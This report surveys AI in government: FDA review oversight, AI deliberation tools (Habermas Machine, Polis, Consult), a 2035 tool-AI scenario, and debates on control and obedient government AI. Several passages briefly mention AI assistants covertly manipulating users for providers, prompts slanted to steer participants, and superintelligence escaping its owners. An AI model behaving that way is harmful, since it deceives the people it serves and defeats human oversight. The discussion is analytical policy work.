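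Using a different supplier's model as a check would help, but perhaps not much. Rhodes also tested the four models, which came from three companies, on operating rules for an AI agent. All four leaned towards saying that code could settle conditions that needed judgement. Even when all four agreed that code was enough, they were wrong 17% of the time.

### What officials have to keep doing

The FDA said at Elsa's launch that its employees remained in charge, according to Law360. That means little unless the official who signs a decision can defend it without the software, since a court will examine the agency's own reasons. A reviewer who approves a drug should know which trial showed the benefit and why two cases of liver failure did not outweigh it, so the reviewer has to read the original evidence on the deciding points, even if Elsa finds the pages. People also have to decide how much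 risk is acceptable, because that choice is made on behalf of patients.

The agency should also record which model its staff used, the prompts they entered and the responses they got. If a version of Gemini turned out to misread a certain kind of table, the FDA could then find the affected decisions and review them again.

Reviewers could gradually lose the ability to do this work. Athni warns that people who rely on AI summaries will have less contact with the evidence and become worse at spotting errors. To counter this, the FDA could have staff review a random sample of applications without AI, then compare their conclusions with Elsa's. If Elsa left something important out of 5% of its summaries, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such summary (1 − 0.95^60). This would keep reviewers skilled and prepare them for the next sudden loss of a supplier. It would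 also take many hours from experienced reviewers, which an agency with more than 1,000 vacancies would struggle to spare.

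## AI mediators and summarisers in public deliberation

Public consultations can produce a lot of text, and governments have begun to use language models to process it. US agencies, for example, use them to sort comments on draft rules. A more ambitious use is to have a model work out what a group of people could agree on. Google DeepMind built the best-known system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

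### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system modelled on a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes something they might all accept. The participants never talk to one another. A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each person spends five minutes writing a short opinion. One language model drafts many possible statements for the group. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to select a statement.

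Working privately, each participant ranks several statements and then writes a criticism of the winning one. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the participants vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

Using rankings instead of scores makes exaggeration less useful. Suppose four people rate statement A at 6 out of 7 and statement B at 5, while a fifth rates A at 1 and B at 7. B wins on total points, 27 to 25, but A wins if only the order counts, because four of the five prefer it. The voting rule also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, attribute most of the system's success to this simulated election.

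### What the experiments found

The researchers compared the machine with people by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. These human mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The human mediators were not professionals, who might have done better.

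The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. Their index is the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one. The average rose by about eight points, equivalent to one group in five moving from a three-to-two split to four to one. In the first set of groups, the share in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

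People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer to agreement, so the mediation seems to matter. But the mediator may not need to be an AI, because opinions also converged in the rounds that human mediators won.

The system gave minority opinions more weight than one might expect from a system that looks for broad approval. The researchers used another model to place each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides of a question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had 29% of the weight in the first statements. After the criticisms, their weight rose to 36%. Members' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

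### What they cannot show about real decisions

The researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, which was the closest they came to a political institution. The assembly met for three one-hour sessions in 2023. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

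Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one heard no experts. The machine does not check facts or inform participants, so a group that shares a mistaken belief can agree on a statement that repeats it. Participants also have no chance to get to know one another, because the procedure is private.

No law or budget depended on the participants' answers. Five people who agree that their town needs more housing may disagree again when someone proposes to build it on a particular field, and a landowner who stood to gain would have more reason to mislead the machine than a paid volunteer does. The surveys came immediately before and after the sessions, so they can't show whether the new opinions lasted. The groups had no more than five members. Tessler and colleagues think the method could work for hundreds of people at once, but they did not test this.

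Later research aims to reduce the work participants must do. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because even with a faster mediator, people still have to read, write and return to the discussion. This would save time, but people who leave the discussion to a representative may never hear an argument that would have changed their minds.

### Polis and vTaiwan

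Governments have more experience with Polis, an open-source program that predates modern language models. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The program then uses statistics to group people who vote alike, and shows which statements divide the groups and which all the groups support.

After the mass protests of 2014, Taiwan adopted Polis as part of vTaiwan, a consultation process that also includes in-person meetings. The first test, in August 2015, was about how to regulate Uber, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*. Staff from the agencies that could change the policy have to take part. Yang and Bachmann (2025) report in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* that vTaiwan has had more than 200,000 participants and contributed to 26 pieces of legislation.

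It is hard to tell how large those contributions were. Uber reached an arrangement with the transport ministry in early 2017 to operate through car rental firms. Two years later the ministry gave in to pressure from the taxi industry and allowed rental firms to charge only by the hour or day, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price* (2020). Finding common ground in a consultation does not stop an organised industry from lobbying afterwards.

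vTaiwan's discussion of AI regulation in December 2024 was much smaller, with 104 people online and 44 in person. Taiwan passed its AI Basic Act a year later (Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025)). But the government had announced its draft in July 2024, as the Ministry of Digital Affairs records, so the discussion could at most have influenced the revisions.

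### Bowling Green's 25-year plan

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green and has about 150,000 people, combined Polis with a language model to plan for rapid growth. For 33 days in early 2025, residents could propose ideas online and vote on each other's. According to County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*, 7,890 people submitted 3,940 ideas and cast more than a million votes, whereas fewer than 200 usually attend the county's public meetings. Volunteers looked for participants at soup kitchens, flea markets and international grocery stores. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

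Woodruff and Carlson report in *How a Kentucky community is using AI* that at least 80% of voters agreed on more than half of the ideas. This is encouraging, but the average participant voted on only about 127 ideas, or about 3% of the total. People also agree more easily on an idea before anyone has to pay for it. Residents broadly liked bike lanes and trails, for example, but the planners' *Community Preferences Analysis* (2026) describes more mixed support where a project would require major tax increases or make driving harder. Residents disliked the idea of branding Bowling Green as an "AI capital".

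Volunteers in eight groups studied the results alongside their own ideas. In April 2026 they recommended nine priorities, including lifelong education and better planning of land and infrastructure (BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026)). The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) announced more meetings and surveys, with a finished plan expected by the end of 2027. The most specific effect of the feedback so far is that the county is considering an amphitheatre for its riverfront, which it was already planning to renew before it asked for feedback.

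### Consult and its human reviewers

The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI developed Consult to sort the responses by theme. Consult first proposes a list of themes for each question, which officials edit and approve. A language model then assigns one or more of the themes to every response.

The incubator measures agreement between Consult and human reviewers with an F1 score:

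F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. If a reviewer chooses themes A and C and Consult finds only A, precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3. The table gives average scores from three live consultations. The last two rows cover responses that came through a campaign website during the benefits consultation.

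| Consultation | Responses reviewed | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | About 2,000 | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | Over 50,000 | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 87,738 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Benefits campaign, first phase | 3,000 | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Benefits campaign, second phase | 1,500 | 0.86 | Not measured |

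Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) concludes from the benefits consultation that Consult agrees with people more than they agree with each other. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because it draws on two different phases. The two human reviewers worked in the first phase, while Consult's score comes from the second, after experts had given further feedback on the themes. The phase can matter a lot, since Consult's score on the campaign responses roughly doubled between the two.

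Reviewers also saw Consult's choices before making their own, and half of the checks took 19 seconds or less. Automation bias may therefore have raised Consult's score. A fairer test would have reviewers start with a blank list. The incubator checked whether Consult was less accurate on responses from disabled people and found no meaningful difference.

For the water review, the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* emphasises that Consult matched at least one of two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other 55% of the time. Matching either of two groups is easier than matching one, so the 55% is better compared with a figure from *Insights*, the incubator's list of evaluations, which reports that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64 to 69% of responses.

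The savings are more convincing. Consult sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. But sorting is only part of the work. When officials used the same technology on 800 responses about digital inclusion, they still had to read every one to write their report.

### Arguments that disappear

Consult can lose a rare but important argument, as can software that sorts comments on US rules. In the second phase of the benefits consultation, reviewers marked 4.5% of the 70,738 responses they checked, or roughly 3,200, as raising a point outside the list of themes. The incubator reasonably took this as a sign that no common theme was missing. But if only one person points out that blind claimants can't complete a new form, that point will never be a common theme.

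Consult could not itself assign a response to "none of the above". Giving it that option, and having staff read every response it put there, would be an inexpensive safeguard. Staff would also need to read a random sample of the rest, because the model could assign an unusual point to a familiar theme that didn't fit. For the water review, officials read stakeholders' responses in detail as well as using Consult.

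The Habermas Machine's 36% weight for minorities has a related weakness, because it measures which side a statement leans towards rather than which reasons it keeps. One remedy is to publish several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* describes methods that Fish and colleagues developed for choosing a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many participants hold them. In a set of ten, a view shared by a tenth of the participants would be entitled to one statement.

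Some critics object to seeking consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant deliberation to be steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. Such a statement would be useful to a council, provided officials did not present the endorsement as support for a policy.

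### Who sets the questions and the prompt

An official who wants a road toll could instruct the drafting model to emphasise everyone's wish for shorter journeys. All the drafts would then lean towards the toll, so having participants vote on them wouldn't remove the slant. Participants' criticisms might correct it, unless the official's prompt also told the model to play those down. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements had shifted opinions in their assembly, but they tested for accidental bias, not deliberate manipulation.

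The organiser of a deliberation has similar power even without a language model. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and found that their results depended partly on the organiser's opening statements and rules for accepting new ones. Polis also reports between two and five opinion groups regardless of how the public is divided, and nobody can reproduce those groups from the votes alone. Gelauff advises organisers to reanalyse the votes after a conversation closes.

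Organisers could publish the prompt, the model version and the anonymised responses. Opponents of the toll could then run the process with a different prompt and compare the statements. Consult's code is already public. Publishing the responses would be harder for consultations on subjects such as disability, where a response can identify its writer even without a name.

### Fake participants

Language models make it easy to invent members of the public, each with a different writing style. Fake accounts can also distort open votes. The average idea in Bowling Green received about 254 votes. If half were in favour, 100 fake accounts that all voted "agree" would raise its support from 50% to 64%. There is no sign that this happened in Bowling Green, but Gelauff excluded two other Polis conversations over concerns about the integrity of their votes.

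Organisers can check identities, though this may deter people who distrust the government. They can also choose the participants themselves, as Tessler and colleagues did for their assembly. After Bowling Green, Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute used this approach for a national project, "We the People", with around 2,500 Americans from every congressional district (PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*). Random selection makes it much harder for a campaign to flood the process, but it excludes residents who aren't picked, even if they have something important to say. A government could let only the selected group vote while accepting written arguments from anyone.

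### Consultation without power

A better summary does not oblige anyone to act on it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also covers the critique by Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who warn that technological solutions of this kind can reinforce depoliticisation. An official could use a statement of common ground to avoid an open argument about who gains and who loses.

Requiring officials to attend, as vTaiwan does, is a partial remedy. Giving participants control over a decision is a stronger one. Yang and Bachmann describe a committee of 37 residents in Winterthur, Switzerland, recruited through 300 random invitations from the city. In 2024 they distributed 381,500 Swiss francs to 35 cultural projects. They divided half the money by discussion and half with an algorithm that gives each member an equal share to spend on projects they voted for. No language model was involved, but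 a council could give the same authority to a group that used one. For decisions too large to hand over, it could promise in advance to answer each main recommendation in writing and give reasons for any it rejected.

### Approval and better decisions

Most of the favourable evidence concerns what people think of these systems. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* cites a survey in which 83% of local residents believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. The Incubator for AI found strong support for Consult among 144 members of the public who discussed it in 18 sessions. Approval matters because people may not take part in a process they distrust, but it can also depend on the summary's format. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat in which people felt better represented by a summary from a voting-theory algorithm than by one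 from Polis.

There is much less evidence about how these tools affect decisions. The British government says Consult helped it decide faster to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, but a faster decision could still be a mistake. Taiwan's 26 pieces of legislation show that the results of consultations can reach lawmakers, but nobody knows what those laws would have contained without vTaiwan.

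Britain runs enough consultations to test this properly. Before seeing any responses, officials could write down the policy they intend to adopt. The government would randomly assign teams to use Consult or sort the responses by hand. Independent experts would then compare how far each team's policy changed and which serious objections it still failed to address. Some effects would take years to appear, but the experts could compare the unaddressed objections as soon as the policies were published.

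## A scenario of 2035 in which AI stays a tool

Aguirre hopes people will one day be able to "talk to a city" by questioning an AI system that has processed the views of millions of residents. Consult and the Habermas Machine are early steps towards this, and neither requires AGI. In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, published a scenario in which a whole society uses AI tools and does without AGI. The project's home page, *AI Pathways*, describes these tools as advanced, controllable and often narrow systems that speed up progress without replacing human judgement.

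Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenario after interviewing experts, and revised it through several rounds of feedback. The 13 contributors include Aguirre, the economist Anton Korinek and researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though they do not necessarily endorse the result. The story starts with a choice to develop tools instead of agents and runs to 2035. Foresight offers it as a starting point for criticism, not as a prediction. Foresight also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about the scenario's milestones. The questions stay open until 2030, so they can test only the first half of the story, roughly.

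Nearly every expert interviewed preferred this kind of future, at least for the near term. Foresight chose the experts, and Aguirre was among them, which weakens this evidence. A reader who commented on the launch had run a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum in which a ban on AI agents got one vote out of 39. But the survey implied a permanent ban, while the experts mostly had an interim arrangement in mind.

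The scenario's institutions include national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. Poverty nevertheless remains a problem. Erkers discusses another tension, between safety and speed, in the Future of Life Institute podcast *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)*.

### What tools can still do to people

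Even if caps, licences or a treaty ruled out AGI, governments would still have to deal with very powerful tools. Aguirre's answer to whether they could do so is "a clear...maybe". The table lists the main risks he describes in *Keep the Future Human* and the institutions he would set up.

| Risk | Institution Aguirre proposes | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge in many hands | Restrictions on releasing powerful models | Developer-controlled access to a few biological models |
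| Impersonation | Labelling laws and systems that trace where content came from | "Bot-or-not" rules in the EU's AI Act; the C2PA industry coalition |
| Job loss | Basic income or assets, and royalties for people's data | Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend |
| Manipulation | Assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to the user | The duties of human lawyers and trustees |
| Concentrated power | Public and non-profit AI developers | LawZero; the US National AI Research Resource |

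Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly criminal. Any of them might refuse or call the police. A capable model could replace the team. Aguirre thinks better versions of current safeguards may be enough to prevent that use as long as companies control access to their models. Companies lose that control once they publish a model's weights, so he wants limits on publication like those on details of nuclear technology.

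C2PA's method attaches a signed record of a file's origin to the file, which helps a newspaper prove that a photograph is genuine. It does much less for a father who gets a call from a clone of his daughter's voice, because the caller won't attach a record. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of campaign demands, asks for clear labels on any AI content that people could mistake for human work, but criminals would ignore that rule too. Aguirre would also make developers liable if their systems generate impersonations, so victims could sue the developer when they can't find the caller.

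On jobs, Aguirre relies on modelling by Korinek and others. They find that wages rise as AI automates more parts of people's work, up to a point, and then collapse when AI replaces the workers entirely. Aguirre concludes that stopping short of AGI would raise productivity without the collapse in wages. That is true only if the tools leave people work to do. Twenty narrow tools that each automate one part of an accountant's job could together replace the accountant, and Aguirre himself expects huge job displacement over a number of years.

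Public funds would have to be enormous to make up for lost wages. A fund that owned $1 trillion of shares in AI companies and paid out 4% a year could give about $150 a year to each of 260 million adults, roughly the number in the United States. To pay each adult $10,000 a year, it would need $65 trillion of shares.

Aguirre doubts that publishing model weights would spread power, and points out that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He prefers developers whose charters require them to serve the public. LawZero comes fairly close to this, though it has not yet released a version of Scientist AI.

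### Assistants that owe their users loyalty

Aguirre expects AI assistants to replace search engines and social media feeds as the main way companies persuade people and make money from them. His remedy is a fiduciary duty, like the legal duty that requires a lawyer to put a client's interests first. An assistant under this duty could not secretly serve its provider or an advertiser.

Suppose a user asks for a hotel near a hospital, and one hotel pays the assistant's provider a $40 commission. A disclosure rule would let the assistant recommend that hotel as long as it mentioned the payment, while a duty of loyalty would forbid letting the payment affect the recommendation. An inspector could check for such an effect by making the same thousand requests with and without the commission and comparing the answers.

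Loyalty is harder to define when what users want may be bad for them. A lonely person might want to talk to the assistant for six hours every night, which would also suit a provider that charges by use. A loyal assistant might suggest calling a friend, but doing so too often would be patronising. Courts have long considered similar questions about doctors and trustees, but these professionals deal with far fewer people and usually know them better.

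The more modest Pro-Human AI Declaration would apply fiduciary duties to AI that does the work of professions already bound by them, such as medicine, finance, law and therapy. Courts could start from existing standards, but a general assistant that recommends hotels would probably not be covered. The declaration also says that companies must not use AI to avoid liability, which matters because a client can sue a disloyal lawyer but not a program.

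### The price of waiting

The scenario explores whether tools can supply many of the benefits people expect from AGI. Aguirre goes further and says they can supply almost everything people want. One of his examples is AlphaFold, which took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth.

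AlphaFold is a favourable example, because biologists had already spent decades collecting protein structures for it to learn from. Where data are scarce, as they are in much of biology, scientists with better tools would still have to do the experiments, and an AI that could plan and run them by itself might be much faster.

Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but argues that almost everyone would still benefit if humanity waited until AGI was safe. At the average risk of death that Carlsmith uses, 0.75% a year, about 7% of people would die during a ten-year wait and about 20% during a thirty-year one. AGI might not have saved most of them. Still, "almost everyone" is a reasonable description if the delay ends in 2035, but a poor one if it lasts for decades.

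The tool world might also be unstable. Gwern's argument that competition favours agents would apply every year until 2035, and better tools would take less work to turn into agents. Aguirre concedes in a note that trying hard to increase capability, generality or autonomy tends to increase the other two. Ten years of improving general chatbots could therefore bring companies close to AGI even if every company obeyed the rules.

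Armed forces have their own reasons to want agents, such as the worry that enemy drones will react before a human operator can approve a response. Aguirre's alternative to a race for AGI is an "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI, in which the US government would fund secure chips, software with mathematically proven properties, and AI for science. This could appeal to a general who believes that superintelligence would escape its owners, but it offers less to one who is more immediately worried about drones.

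### Resilience instead of bans

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also want AI to remain under human control but oppose bans on capability. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to earlier general technologies such as electricity, which changed society profoundly but gradually. They expect AI to keep getting more capable and would focus on limiting the power people give it.

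Narayanan and Kapoor's version of control does not require tools in Karnofsky's sense. They argue that if a person has to approve every action, the person usually ends up approving without checking, or the product loses to a less safe one. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security. For example, the software that opens the chlorine valve could have access only to that valve, and a separate circuit breaker could shut the software down if the chlorine level passed a fixed limit.

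Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary regulation can stop companies from competing by cutting corners on safety. Waymo was careful and became the leader in self-driving cars, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. This example is encouraging, but a car crash is visible and officials can usually tell whose car it was. Manipulation by an AI assistant is much harder to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that things went differently with social media, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

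*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents Kapoor and Narayanan's case against bans in more detail. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers.

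They cite a precedent from the early internet, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. The government also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed these policies, and encryption now protects online banking.

Governments would focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They could help schools, hospitals and power companies use AI to find their security weaknesses before cyberattackers do. They could also screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI, and they don't fail all at once when somebody finds a cheaper way to train a model.

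Aguirre also expects every AI capability to spread eventually, but he wants restrictions to hold until defences are ready. If restrictions gain only a few months, that will not be enough time, because the defences are not close to ready. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build resilience, because it requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a company. In Foresight's companion scenario, about decentralised and defensive technology, rich communities can afford robust backup systems while poorer ones remain vulnerable.

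*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that AI could have gradual effects at first and still be unlike any earlier technology, but accepts that the policy conclusions may be right anyway. The objection would matter more for Aguirre, because no amount of hospital cybersecurity would help against a superintelligence that nobody could control.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Metaculus tested 173 bots on 297 questions about events in early 2026, and professional forecasters kept only a small lead over the best bots. That small lead is consistent with both groups being close to a limit, but also with the bots being about to overtake the professionals. If bots clearly outperform professionals in later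 tournaments, it will be harder to argue that AI cannot do much better than skilled people with simple tools.

### Obedient software in place of civil servants

Resilience offers little protection against a government that misuses AI it lawfully owns. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) observes that presidents need other people to carry out their orders. Some soldiers and civil servants refuse because of their consciences, their reputations, or the risk of prison for obeying an illegal order. An AI system could be completely obedient, and one system might eventually do the work of a whole department.

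LawAI imagines a system that combines intelligence reports, data from brokers, security camera footage and mortgage applications. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of undetected crimes. A malicious government could use it only against its opponents, and those who had broken some law would find it very hard to win in court by arguing that the government had singled them out.

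A supplier can try to prevent such uses, but it may not succeed. The FDA lost access to Claude because of a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models that went to court. LawAI notes that a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but this does not settle the case.

LawAI wants Congress to decide instead. Congress would list protected uses, such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home, and forbid AI for them by default. To deploy a system for one of these uses, the president would have to send Congress a technical description, the test results and rules about who may operate it. A new congressional office, with separate staff for each party, would examine the proposal. Congress could add conditions, including an expiry date, and would approve the deployment by passing an ordinary law. Officials and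 suppliers who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

One objection to this proposal is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. Gridlock would at least keep the ban in place, though it would also block useful systems. The protection would be weakest when the president's party controlled Congress, since that majority could approve a dangerous system or repeal the requirement.

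The proposal also has a gap that would matter especially in a world of AI tools. Congress would approve narrow AI in advance because LawAI thinks it is unlikely to replace enough civil servants to be destabilising. But a few loyal officials could use one narrow tool to match records, another to rank suspects and a third to draft warrant applications, passing the results from one to the next. Even simple automation can do harm, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did using only arithmetic.

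Human objectors don't always stop abuses. Sandra Palmen's superiors at the Dutch tax authority ignored her advice that the authority had acted unlawfully. But her advice left a written record, and a set of connected tools might not leave one. Congress could narrow the exemption by requiring approval for any connected set of tools that could investigate more than a certain number of people a year.
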